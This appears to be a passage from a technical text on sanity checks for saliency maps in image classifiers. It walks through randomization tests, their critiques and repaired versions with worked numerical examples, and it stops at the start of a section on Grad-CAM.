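Localization and insertion scores compare maps of a trained network, so they don't show whether a map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by destroying what a network had learned and computing its maps again. If a map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

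"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model and no training data. For three photographs, the edge detector's output looks strikingly similar to the maps of some saliency methods. A viewer who sees the edges of a bird highlighted can easily mistake them for the reason the model chose the label "bird".

Every saliency method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that leave its maps unchanged. Some are harmless. For example, adding a constant to the class score has no effect on a gradient map. But if a method's maps don't depend on the trained weights, the method can't help find faults in those weights. Passing a randomization test is therefore necessary for a faithful method, but it isn't sufficient, because random noise generated with the weights as its seed would change completely whenever the weights changed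 and still explain nothing.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces trained weights with random numbers. In its cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layer, which outputs the class scores, and computed a new map. They then did the same for each layer below, keeping the earlier layers random, until the whole network was random. This took 17 stages for Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers a method depends on.

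For the model 3a − 2b, replacing the weights 3 and −2 with −1 and 4 changes the gradient map from (3, −2) to (−1, 4). The effect of replacing weights is harder to predict in a deep network, because the map depends on many layers and on the input.

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of them. Since shuffled labels follow no pattern, the network could only memorize them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels. If a method produced the same maps for a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses as for one trained on the true diagnoses, its maps would not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

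Besides Inception v3, the study used a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers. The researchers trained both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. When trained on the true labels, the two networks classified 99.2 and 98.7 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly. The published results of the label test come from these small networks.

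### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues looked at the maps and also compared them with four measures:

- Rank correlation of absolute values compares the order of the pixels by size and ignores their signs.
- Rank correlation with signs treats a large negative value as the opposite of a large positive one.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and is 1 for identical maps.
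- The correlation of gradient histograms compares the directions in which brightness changes across each map. "Gradient" here refers to the map as a picture, not to the model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used SSIM and the gradient histograms only for ImageNet. As a baseline for low similarity, it compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, all four average similarity scores were within 0.005 of zero, so high values are not accidental. But noise has no outline, so this check doesn't show how similar two unrelated maps of the same bird would be.

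### Plain gradients and Grad-CAM

The plain gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially with random weights and with shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed too. Its maps changed as the weights became random, and they broke up into more separate patches with shuffled labels.

In the two-map example from the Grad-CAM section, A^1 was active at the top left, on the cat, and A^2 at the bottom right, on the dog, with weights of 0.5 and −1. If randomizing the layers above changes these weights to −1 and 0.5, the Grad-CAM map changes from [[2, 0], [0, 0]] to [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and the bright patch moves from the cat to the dog. The feature maps themselves stay as trained until the cascade reaches the layers that compute them. If most of them are active on the same object, many random weightings will still highlight that object.

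Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, the Inception v3 maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed closer to the originals than those of any other method, with about the same similarity for all three. SSIM may exaggerate the similarity for Grad-CAM, because its maps are smooth and often zero over large areas. In a window where both maps are zero, SSIM is exactly 1, even if the bright patch elsewhere has moved.

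The Guided Grad-CAM result suggests that at least some of the similarity was real. Guided Grad-CAM maps are zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, so if Grad-CAM's patch had moved off the bird, the bird would have vanished from them too. Adebayo and colleagues reported no change in Guided Grad-CAM, which suggests that the patch often still covered the object. They set no threshold for passing, so whether Grad-CAM passed depends on how much change one considers enough.

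### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the tests. Their maps did not change during the cascade, for any network or dataset, and barely changed when the researchers randomized single layers. Adebayo and colleagues also tested an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The trained network's guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights, so a radiologist could not have learned anything about the trained model from it.

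When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Someone who saw only one of these maps might therefore have accepted it. In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks.

### Integrated Gradients keeps the outline

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both gave mixed results. In the cascade for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The maps also remained similar to the original as measured by the rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the gradient histograms. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Roughly the same pixels had large values,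 but their signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became arbitrary.

In the label test too, the signs in the map changed but the digit was still easy to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. The risk is greatest when software draws only absolute values, because the changed signs are then lost.

The cause is the factor x_i − x'_i in the formula. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by an average gradient, so the image still shows in the map when the gradients are random. For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. If the trained network's average gradients are 2, −1, 3, −2, 1 and −3, the products are 0, 0, 2.7, −1.6, 0 and 0. A random network with average gradients of −1, 3, −2, 1, 2 and −1 gives 0, 0, −1.8, 0.8, 0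 and 0. The nonzero values change sign, but both maps highlight the same two pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying a fixed image by different sets of random numbers in place of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially for images that are mostly black. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the two sets of gradients are independent of the image and of each other, and let m be the average absolute gradient in each. Across the pixels, the two absolute maps then have the covariance

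m² · Var(|x|)

This covariance is positive for any image whose pixels vary in brightness. If the maps keep their signs, the covariance is zero when the gradients average zero. For example, if a white digit (value 1) on a black background (value 0) covers a fifth of the picture and the gradients are normally distributed, the ordinary correlation between the two maps is about 0.58 with absolute values and 0 with signs. A correlation of 0.58 would look like evidence of agreement, even though the two models have nothing in common.

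### An error in the linear example

Adebayo and colleagues also worked out what each method returns for a linear model, F(x) = w·x. For Integrated Gradients, they mistakenly give the attributions as (x − x')·w/2, because they multiply the gradient by the position along the path before integrating. The gradient of a linear model is w at every point on the path, so the integral is w and the correct attributions are (x − x')·w.

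The extra factor of one half would break completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in score. For 3a − 2b, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the score rises by 1. The correct attributions are 3 and −2, which add up to 1, but the printed formula gives 1.5 and −1, which add up to 0.5. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because halving every value changes neither the order of the pixels nor a rescaled map. The conclusion from the example also holds. With random weights, the gradient map of a linear model is white noise, and the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the input.

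### How one random filter finds edges

Multiplication by the input cannot explain why guided backpropagation maps resemble edges, because that method doesn't multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues showed that convolution followed by a ReLU can produce edges by itself. Their model slides one 3-by-3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU to every response and adds up the results. For a pixel away from the border, the gradient of this sum is

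∂F/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl, with k and l running from −1 to 1

Here a is 1 where the ReLU's input is at least zero and 0 where it is negative. The pixel's gradient therefore depends on the image only through the nine values of a around it. In an area of even brightness, these nine values are the same for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some ReLUs switch off, so the sum includes a different selection of the filter's weights.

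A single row of pixels shows the same effect. Suppose the filter computes 2 times the left neighbour, plus the pixel itself, minus 2 times the right neighbour, and the row continues unchanged beyond both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
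| ReLU | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat areas, although one is five times as bright as the other. The gradient's largest absolute values, 2, 2 and 3, are around the edge between pixels 4 and 5. The filter is untrained, and the map shows only where the brightness changes.

In this one-layer model, even the plain gradient behaves like an edge detector, although it passes the weight test in deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggested that a similar principle might hold for stacked layers. They also pointed out that a convolutional network's architecture favours certain patterns even when its weights are random. This is why researchers have been able to use untrained networks to remove noise from photographs and fill in missing parts. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may therefore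 still carry information about the architecture, but few people use saliency maps to study architecture.

### Why later layers drop out

There is also a mathematical explanation for guided backpropagation's behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues report that Nie and Zhang proved the method partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions, including random normally distributed weights. Such a reconstruction looks much the same whichever network produces it.

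In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same problem in a wider family of methods, which pass a custom relevance score back through the network instead of the gradient. They ran the cascading test on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, with 200 images for each. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when the last layer was random. Most of the other methods also failed, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each score among the values that produced it. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative scores affect each other.

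Many of these methods pass back only positive amounts, which is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix without negative entries at each layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector towards the same direction. For example, if each layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), two classes that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) move to (2, 1) and (1, 2) after one layer, (5, 4) and (4, 5) after two, and (14, 13) and (13, 14) after three. The vectors then point in almost the same direction, so the two classes get almost identical maps. For one photograph, a version of relevance propagation that passes back only positive amounts gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

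This theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which removes negative values in a different way. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and Zhang's analysis for that case. The problem doesn't affect Integrated Gradients, which uses ordinary gradients and so keeps their negative values. The outline in its maps comes from multiplying by the input, not from insensitivity to the later layers.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading the maps of these modified methods as displays of the input information that the model uses, rather than as scores for each pixel. It notes that such maps have helped researchers detect spurious correlations in models. Even so, if a map looks nearly identical for a random network, it gives little reason to think that the trained network uses the information shown.

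### A pass mark for the weight test

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, added a pass threshold, which the original study lacked. They randomized one layer at a time in five convolutional networks, including Inception v3, and compared the maps of 900 ImageNet photographs. A method passed if its average SSIM was 0.99 or lower. They took this number from a study of how people rate picture quality, in which an SSIM of at least 0.99 corresponded to "excellent".

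All seven methods passed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This is only weak evidence against the 2018 verdict, because the threshold is very lenient. A method whose maps kept an average SSIM of 0.98 would pass, although most viewers would struggle to see any difference. Sriram and Conati intended the test to detect whether maps change at all. The sensitivity scores of the two guided methods varied widely between networks and were lowest on VGG-16 and the two ResNets, while the other five methods were consistently sensitive.

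Sriram and Conati also report that the 2018 code for the two guided methods was flawed, citing Sixt and colleagues. But Sixt and colleagues used different software and still found that guided backpropagation maps did not change when the last layer was randomized, so the failure doesn't depend on the original code.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Guided Integrated Gradients appeared in 2021, so the 2018 study did not include it. Kapishnikov and colleagues did not run either randomization test on it in their own experiments, but the method's formula is enough to predict part of a test's result.

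Since a pixel on a guided path only ever moves towards its final value, its attribution is

(x_i − x'_i) · (average gradient of pixel i over the distance it moves)

Integrated Gradients has the same form, except that it averages the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. Guided Integrated Gradients therefore keeps the factor that preserves the outline. For a white digit on a black background with a black baseline, every background pixel gets exactly 0, whether the network is trained, random or fitted to shuffled labels, so any nonzero attributions must lie on the digit. With a white baseline, the strokes get 0 instead and the digit appears as a gap. Anchors make no difference, because a pixel that starts at its final value keeps that value along the whole path. But the signs of the nonzero values depend on the gradients, so random weights should scramble them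 as they do for Integrated Gradients.

The effect on ordinary photographs is harder to predict, since few pixels match the baseline exactly. The clarity of the outline then depends on how much the average gradients vary from pixel to pixel. Random weights also change the order in which the guided method moves pixels, so its maps could change either more or less than those of Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues compared partly trained networks and found no significant trend for the guided method. That could mean that the outline was there from the start, or that the maps fluctuate too much to show a trend.

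### Object detectors

An object detector names each object in a picture and draws a box around it, so a saliency map can explain either the label or the position of one side of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran both randomization tests on detectors. They tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, but not Grad-CAM.

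For the weight test, they inspected the maps of 15 detections for each of three detectors and scored six visual features of the maps from a random network. For example, a method gained a point if the texture of its map had changed and lost one if the map resembled an edge detector's output. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights, and the maximum was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
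|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The versions with SmoothGrad scored the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. But part of the difference between detectors comes from the method. Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. On this detector, guided backpropagation is therefore the same as the plain gradient, which had already passed in 2018, so the good result for EfficientDet-D0 does not show that guided backpropagation is reliable.

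With random weights, Faster R-CNN's maps showed a checkerboard pattern that had little to do with the picture. SSIM stayed fairly high because the maps contained similar grids, even when the grids had shifted. Padmanabhan and colleagues state in one place that all the methods passed the weight test and in another that Faster R-CNN failed it. The study used 15 detections and a score based on visual inspection, so it is better evidence that results can differ between detectors than it is for ranking them.

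For the label test, the researchers trained an SSD detector to find marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons. They trained a second copy on random labels and inaccurate boxes until it reached a mean average precision of 80 per cent on the training images. None of the methods failed the test, but for some objects only the texture and strength of the map changed. In their examples for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the highest values in the two networks' maps of the same object differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. The usual rescaling would make both maps equally bright.

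### Transformers

Jeanneret and colleagues ran the cascading weight test in 2025 on their Hindered Transformer, the model described earlier in which image patches never exchange information. They randomized the classification layer first and then worked down, comparing the absolute values of each new map with those of the original. Both rank and ordinary correlation fell below 0.5, then levelled off as they randomized more layers.

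A low correlation shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, but Jeanneret and colleagues took it as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The better argument for their maps is that they are exact by design.

The result also doesn't carry over to the many versions of Grad-CAM for ordinary vision transformers. Randomizing the classification layer changes the gradients but not the attention weights below it, so a version that uses attention weights as feature maps would keep the same maps at that stage and change only how it combines them. A version that uses token values would also keep its feature maps, but because those maps are different, it might preserve more or less of the original pattern. A pass for one version would therefore not show that the others pass.

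## Whether the randomization tests measure what they claim

Critics of the randomization tests accept that a saliency map should depend on the model it explains. They question whether a map that stays similar after randomization always reveals a fault in the method, and whether a map that changes more is better. Their objections concern how the 2018 studies compared maps, which images they used, and what remained of the network after randomization.

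### Absolute values and shared zeros

The dispute began before "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" appeared. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used rank correlation to compare maps from trained and random networks on 200 images per dataset, and found the maps similar. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three developers of Integrated Gradients, replied in a note that discussed only that method and only MNIST digits.

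Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline their attributions are 0 for any network. Taking absolute values makes the shared zeros the lowest values in both maps, so the two rankings agree about most of the picture. If a fraction z of the pixels are shared zeros and the remaining values are unrelated, the rank correlation in a large image is

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

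This gives a rank correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. When the signs are kept, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive values, and no longer raise the correlation. The signed correlation fell to 0 as Sundararajan and Taly randomized the network.

They also kept the absolute values but compared only the pixels that were not black. The correlation, averaged over 50 images, then dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized and levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gave results with almost the same correlation, 0.424. The remaining similarity therefore comes from multiplying by the input, as described earlier.

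The way software draws the maps has a similar effect. Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative attributions separately, and parts of the digit 8 switched sign as the weights became random. The sum of the attributions also shrank, because the method is complete and the network's score for the original label fell. Rescaling each map to the same range hides this drop.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also found that signed correlations fell to about zero, so the two sides largely agree about the numbers. They disagree about whether to judge a map with or without its signs. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualizations needed more work, and said their own work had not shown the methods to be trustworthy. A map can also pass the signed comparison easily, since random signs bring the correlation to about zero even if all of the map's structure comes from the picture. The verdict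 on Integrated Gradients therefore applies to the method combined with a way of displaying its maps.

### Pictures that contain only one object

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images can determine the result of a randomization test. An MNIST image shows a digit on a blank background, and the map of a network trained to read digits should mark the digit. Because the background is blank, an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit's strokes, and its map may rightly mark the digit too. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs could have a similar effect because they show a single centred object, which the label names.

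Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: the task, the image, the choice between a trained and a random model, and the map. The image and the model both affect the map. The task affects the model, because developers train the model on it, and it affects the image, because the test images come from the same task. This creates a second link between model and map, which runs back from the model to the task and then through the image. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding, and propose averaging the difference between the two maps over several tasks:

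Λ(x) = Σ_τ [S(x; M_τ) − S(x; M')] · Pr(τ | x)

Here S(x; M) is the map of image x for model M, M_τ is the network trained on task τ, M' is the random network, and Pr(τ | x) is the probability that an image like x came from task τ. The 2018 weight test corresponds to using only the ordinary task for each dataset.

"Confounding" may be the wrong name for this objection. The 2018 test compared two maps of the same image, which already blocks confounding through the image. The formula still matters because "trained" means a different network for each task, and those networks can produce different maps of the same image. So the objection is that the test covered too narrow a range of tasks, including some where even a good method might show little change.

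Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the trained and random networks ought to have different maps, and compared plain gradients with guided backpropagation:

- They deleted half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. For intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Each network's maps marked the object it had to name, and both differed visibly from the random network's maps.
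- They paired small ImageNet photographs, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label always came from the first group, and the position varied. After further training on the pairs, a ResNet18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy, and its maps marked only the relevant photograph. The maps of a random network, and of the same ResNet18 before this training, marked both.

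Suppose that in the first experiment the ordinary task and the new one are equally likely. An intact digit is twice as common in the ordinary task, so the weights in the formula are 2/3 for the ordinary task and 1/3 for the new one. Even if the ordinary task contributes no difference, the average is a third of the difference found in the new task, so it is not zero.

Guided backpropagation passes in all three cases. The evidence is example maps compared by eye, without a similarity score, but the espresso and baboon pair convincingly shows that the method's maps can depend on training. This does not account for the original failure, however. In 2018, the plain gradient changed on the same networks and pictures, which suggests that there was a change to detect. Also, two maps that both mark a bird can still differ in detail, but the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks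 were almost identical.

Yona and Greenfeld still hold that maps that do not depend on a model should not be used to explain it. But they conclude that the randomization test is too weak to rank methods, because guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass it when the task is suitable. They suggest comparing how well methods work for a given task, using images designed so that the right answer is known.

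### Noise that looks like sensitivity

The plain gradient's large change has another possible explanation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) begins with two tests that ranked saliency methods differently. In the first, Binder and colleagues replaced the regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the class probability fell. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, three networks and 30 blurred regions per photograph (details in the supplement). Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation did worse than those three.

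They traced part of the disagreement to the similarity measures. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the covariance is never negative, the expected SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is zero, as it is for two patches of unrelated noise. A map of random numbers therefore gets an almost ideal score in the weight test. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference, so switching to either doesn't solve the problem.

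A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the trained and random maps share a component with variance P, such as the outline of a bird, and each has its own unrelated noise with variance N. Their correlation is

P / (P + N)

If a saliency map stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, the correlation between the maps before and after is 1. Adding independent noise with four times the map's variance to each lowers the correlation to 0.2, so the method appears to pass the test even though the noise adds no information about the model. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary from pixel to pixel much like noise, and Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method to do well in the test may select for noisier maps. The same caution applies to the Hindered Transformer that Jeanneret and colleagues tested in 2025, because a correlation below 0.5 can come from noise as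 well as from dependence on what the network learned.

Rescaling can add further variation. The 2018 study divided maps by their largest absolute value, which may depend on a single pixel. Suppose a map has 100 pixels with the value 1, and one rises to 10. Dividing by the maximum then shrinks the other 99 values from 1 to 0.1. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared value, which leaves the 99 values at about 0.71.

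The noise argument casts more doubt on the tests' rankings of methods than on the failures they report. If a method with little noise returns the same map after its model has lost everything it learned, noise cannot explain the result. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test also has limits, since the altered pictures are partly implausible and a different alteration gives different results. The comparison also lacks an edge detector, so it doesn't show how much of guided backpropagation's success depends on the network. Several of these researchers, including Binder, helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which had done badly in the randomization tests. This is a reason to look closely at their choice of experiments, but it doesn't affect the proofs.

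### What remains when the top layers are random

Another objection is that the cascading test randomizes layers from the class scores down, so the lower layers are still trained for most of its stages. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a faithful map should keep part of its pattern during those stages.

A pixel that the lower layers ignore can't affect anything above them. If the lower layers compute h = a + b and discard a third pixel, c, then c has no effect on the score whatever random weights follow, and a faithful map gives it 0 before and after the randomization. Binder and colleagues illustrated this by keeping a VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest five times. In photographs of a fish, a golf ball and a church, the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked details such as the outline of the fish and the flagstick as important, and the surface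 of a lake and the grass as unimportant.

Skip connections also preserve information. In a ResNet, each block adds the output of its weighted layers to a copy of its input, and randomizing the block's weights leaves that copy intact. Similarly, in the model F = 3a + r·b, where r is a random weight, the attribution of b changes with r, but a should keep its contribution of 3a. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and in their examples the maps barely changed. Because the model had changed only in part, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

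The third reason is that large activations usually remain influential even with random weights. Take two groups of positive activations, with every value in the large group at least K times every value in the small group. Multiply each activation by a random weight from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and add up each group. If the large group's total is positive, the probability that the small group's total reaches it is at most

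1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(size of the small group / size of the large group)

With groups of equal size and K = 5, the probability is about 6 per cent. It rises to about 12 per cent when there are four times as many small activations as large ones. So if the trained feature maps respond five times as strongly to the bird as to the sky, a random layer on top will usually still give the bird more influence. This may help explain why Grad-CAM maps stayed fairly similar in the 2018 cascade.

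These arguments apply only while part of the trained network remains. At the last stage of the cascade every layer is random, so trained activations cannot explain why guided backpropagation maps still looked the same. But the arguments do show that it is wrong to expect a similarity of zero after randomizing only the top layers, or to prefer whichever method comes closest to it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has any effect on the maps. They suggest that randomizing from the bottom layer up might make a better test, because it removes the strongly activated features first.

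### Repaired versions of the weight test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues developed two replacements for the weight test. Some of these researchers had also worked on the 2023 critique.

The smooth version of the test randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Before comparing the trained and randomized networks, it averages each one's maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does. In tests on ImageNet photographs, the averaging made the maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad look considerably less changed by the randomization, as the noise argument predicts, but hardly affected those from guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between any two of the seven methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

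Hedström and colleagues present this as support for the claim that noise had favoured gradient methods. But roughly nine-tenths of the difference between the methods remained. Either noise accounts for only a small part of it, or averaging 50 copies leaves much of the noise in place. The procedure also needs 50 times as many maps, and it removes noise that users would see in practice.

The efficient version needs only two maps per picture, one from the trained network and one from a fully random network. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the values are spread:

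ξ = −Σ_i p_i · log(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. The test score is the relative increase in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less informative map with more widely spread values, so a higher score is better. If 90 per cent of the trained map's pixels fall in one bin and 10 per cent in another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random map spreads its pixels evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is about 3.3.

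This avoids SSIM, but entropy doesn't depend on where the values are. In an earlier example, new weights moved Grad-CAM's bright patch from the cat to the dog, changing the map from [[2, 0], [0, 0]] to [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. Both maps have three cells in one bin and one in another, so their entropy is the same and the test would record no change, although comparing positions would have detected the move.

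Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten saliency methods and a map of random numbers, using four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and the rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. The random map ranked lower than in the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings it still scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

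To compare the tests, the researchers altered the pictures or the network weights, once slightly and once severely. A reliable test should give stable scores and rankings after slight changes and different ones after severe changes. A perfectly reliable test scores 1. The figures below are averages over the four sets of saliency methods the researchers used for each combination.

| Dataset and network | Efficient | Smooth | Original |
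|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.661 | 0.637 | 0.628 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.675 | 0.592 | 0.572 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.645 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.610 | 0.621 | 0.602 |

In the 16 comparisons behind these averages, the original test never ranked first, though it beat one of its two replacements in half of them. The efficient version is clearly better on digits, but all three tests score within 0.02 of each other on ImageNet photographs, where people are more likely to need help understanding a network. A test can also be reliable in this sense without being valid, because it can react consistently to damage and still fail to identify the maps that best describe the model.

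### A method designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the saliency method instead of the test. They noticed that gradient times input often marks the same pixels for every class. In their maps of a handwritten 3, the digit was clearly visible whether the chosen label was 3, 5 or 7. So they made the classes compete for each pixel.

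Their method computes gradient times input for all classes. A pixel with a positive value for the chosen class keeps it only if no other class has a higher value there. A pixel with a negative value keeps it only if no other class has a lower one. All other pixels become 0. For example:

| Pixel | Value for "3" | Value for "5" | Value for "7" | Final map for "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower curve | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
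| Top stroke | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Left edge | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Comparing values between classes makes sense only if they are on the same scale, and completeness provides one. In a ReLU network with no added constants, multiplying the input by λ multiplies the score by λ, so F(λx) = λF(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂F/∂x_i = F(x)

In a network without added constants, the values for each class therefore add up to that class's score. Most networks have added constants, but Gupta and Arora found an approximately linear relationship between the sums and the scores in a VGG-19.

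In a random network, no class is systematically favoured at any pixel. With k classes, Gupta and Arora estimate that the chosen class keeps a pixel with probability 1/k. The probability is closer to 2/k, because the class keeps a pixel if it has either the highest positive or the lowest negative value. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the map is almost blank either way. In a trained network, the chosen class usually has a much higher score than the others, so it keeps enough pixels to leave a recognisable map.

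The experiments gave the expected results. Randomizing any layer of VGG-19 left the competitive map for a photograph of a bird almost blank, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. Adding competition to layer-wise relevance propagation removed much, but not all, of the bird's outline. In the label test, which used a network trained on shuffled digit labels, the ordinary method's map showed a visible 3 and the competitive map showed no recognisable digit.

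These results confirm that the filter removes pixels when the classes have no learned preferences. They don't show that the pixels it keeps are the right ones, because their values come unchanged from gradient times input. A cruder method would also pass the weight test. It could show the output of an edge detector whenever the network's top probability exceeds 90 per cent, and a blank image otherwise. A random network would rarely reach that probability, so most of its maps would be blank. The trained network's maps would show edges, which may have had nothing to do with its decision.

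Competition can also hide features that raised the score for a class. In the example, the top stroke raises the score for "3" but disappears from the map because it raises the score for "5" more. Fur that counts towards every breed of dog could disappear from the map for one breed in the same way, even though the network used it. The map is useful for understanding why the network preferred one class to the others, but misleading as a record of everything that contributed to the score. Gupta and Arora themselves called for subtler checks that disturb the network less.

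### What failing and passing imply

A failure counts against a method when we have good reason to think the two networks use different parts of the picture. This is true of the espresso and baboon pairs, because the label depends on only one of the two photographs. If a method's maps marked both photographs equally before and after training, a developer could not use them to check whether the network had learned to ignore the baboon. An unchanged map of a lone MNIST digit would be much weaker evidence, and after randomizing one block of a ResNet, an unchanged map might even be correct.

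Random numbers and the edge detector with a confidence threshold can also pass a randomization test, so passing is not evidence that a method is faithful. The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat when the model's weights were randomized, so all the methods pass a yes-or-no version of the test. To choose among them, a developer needs tests that distinguish correct changes in a map from incorrect ones.

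## Grad-CAM maps that mark regions the model did not use

A Grad-CAM map can mark regions that lowered the class score or had no effect on it, because the method averages each feature map's gradients into a single weight. The 2018 randomization tests don't detect this problem, since they check only whether a map changes with the model. Papers still cite Grad-CAM's good result in those tests when they introduce the method, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does.

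### What averaging loses

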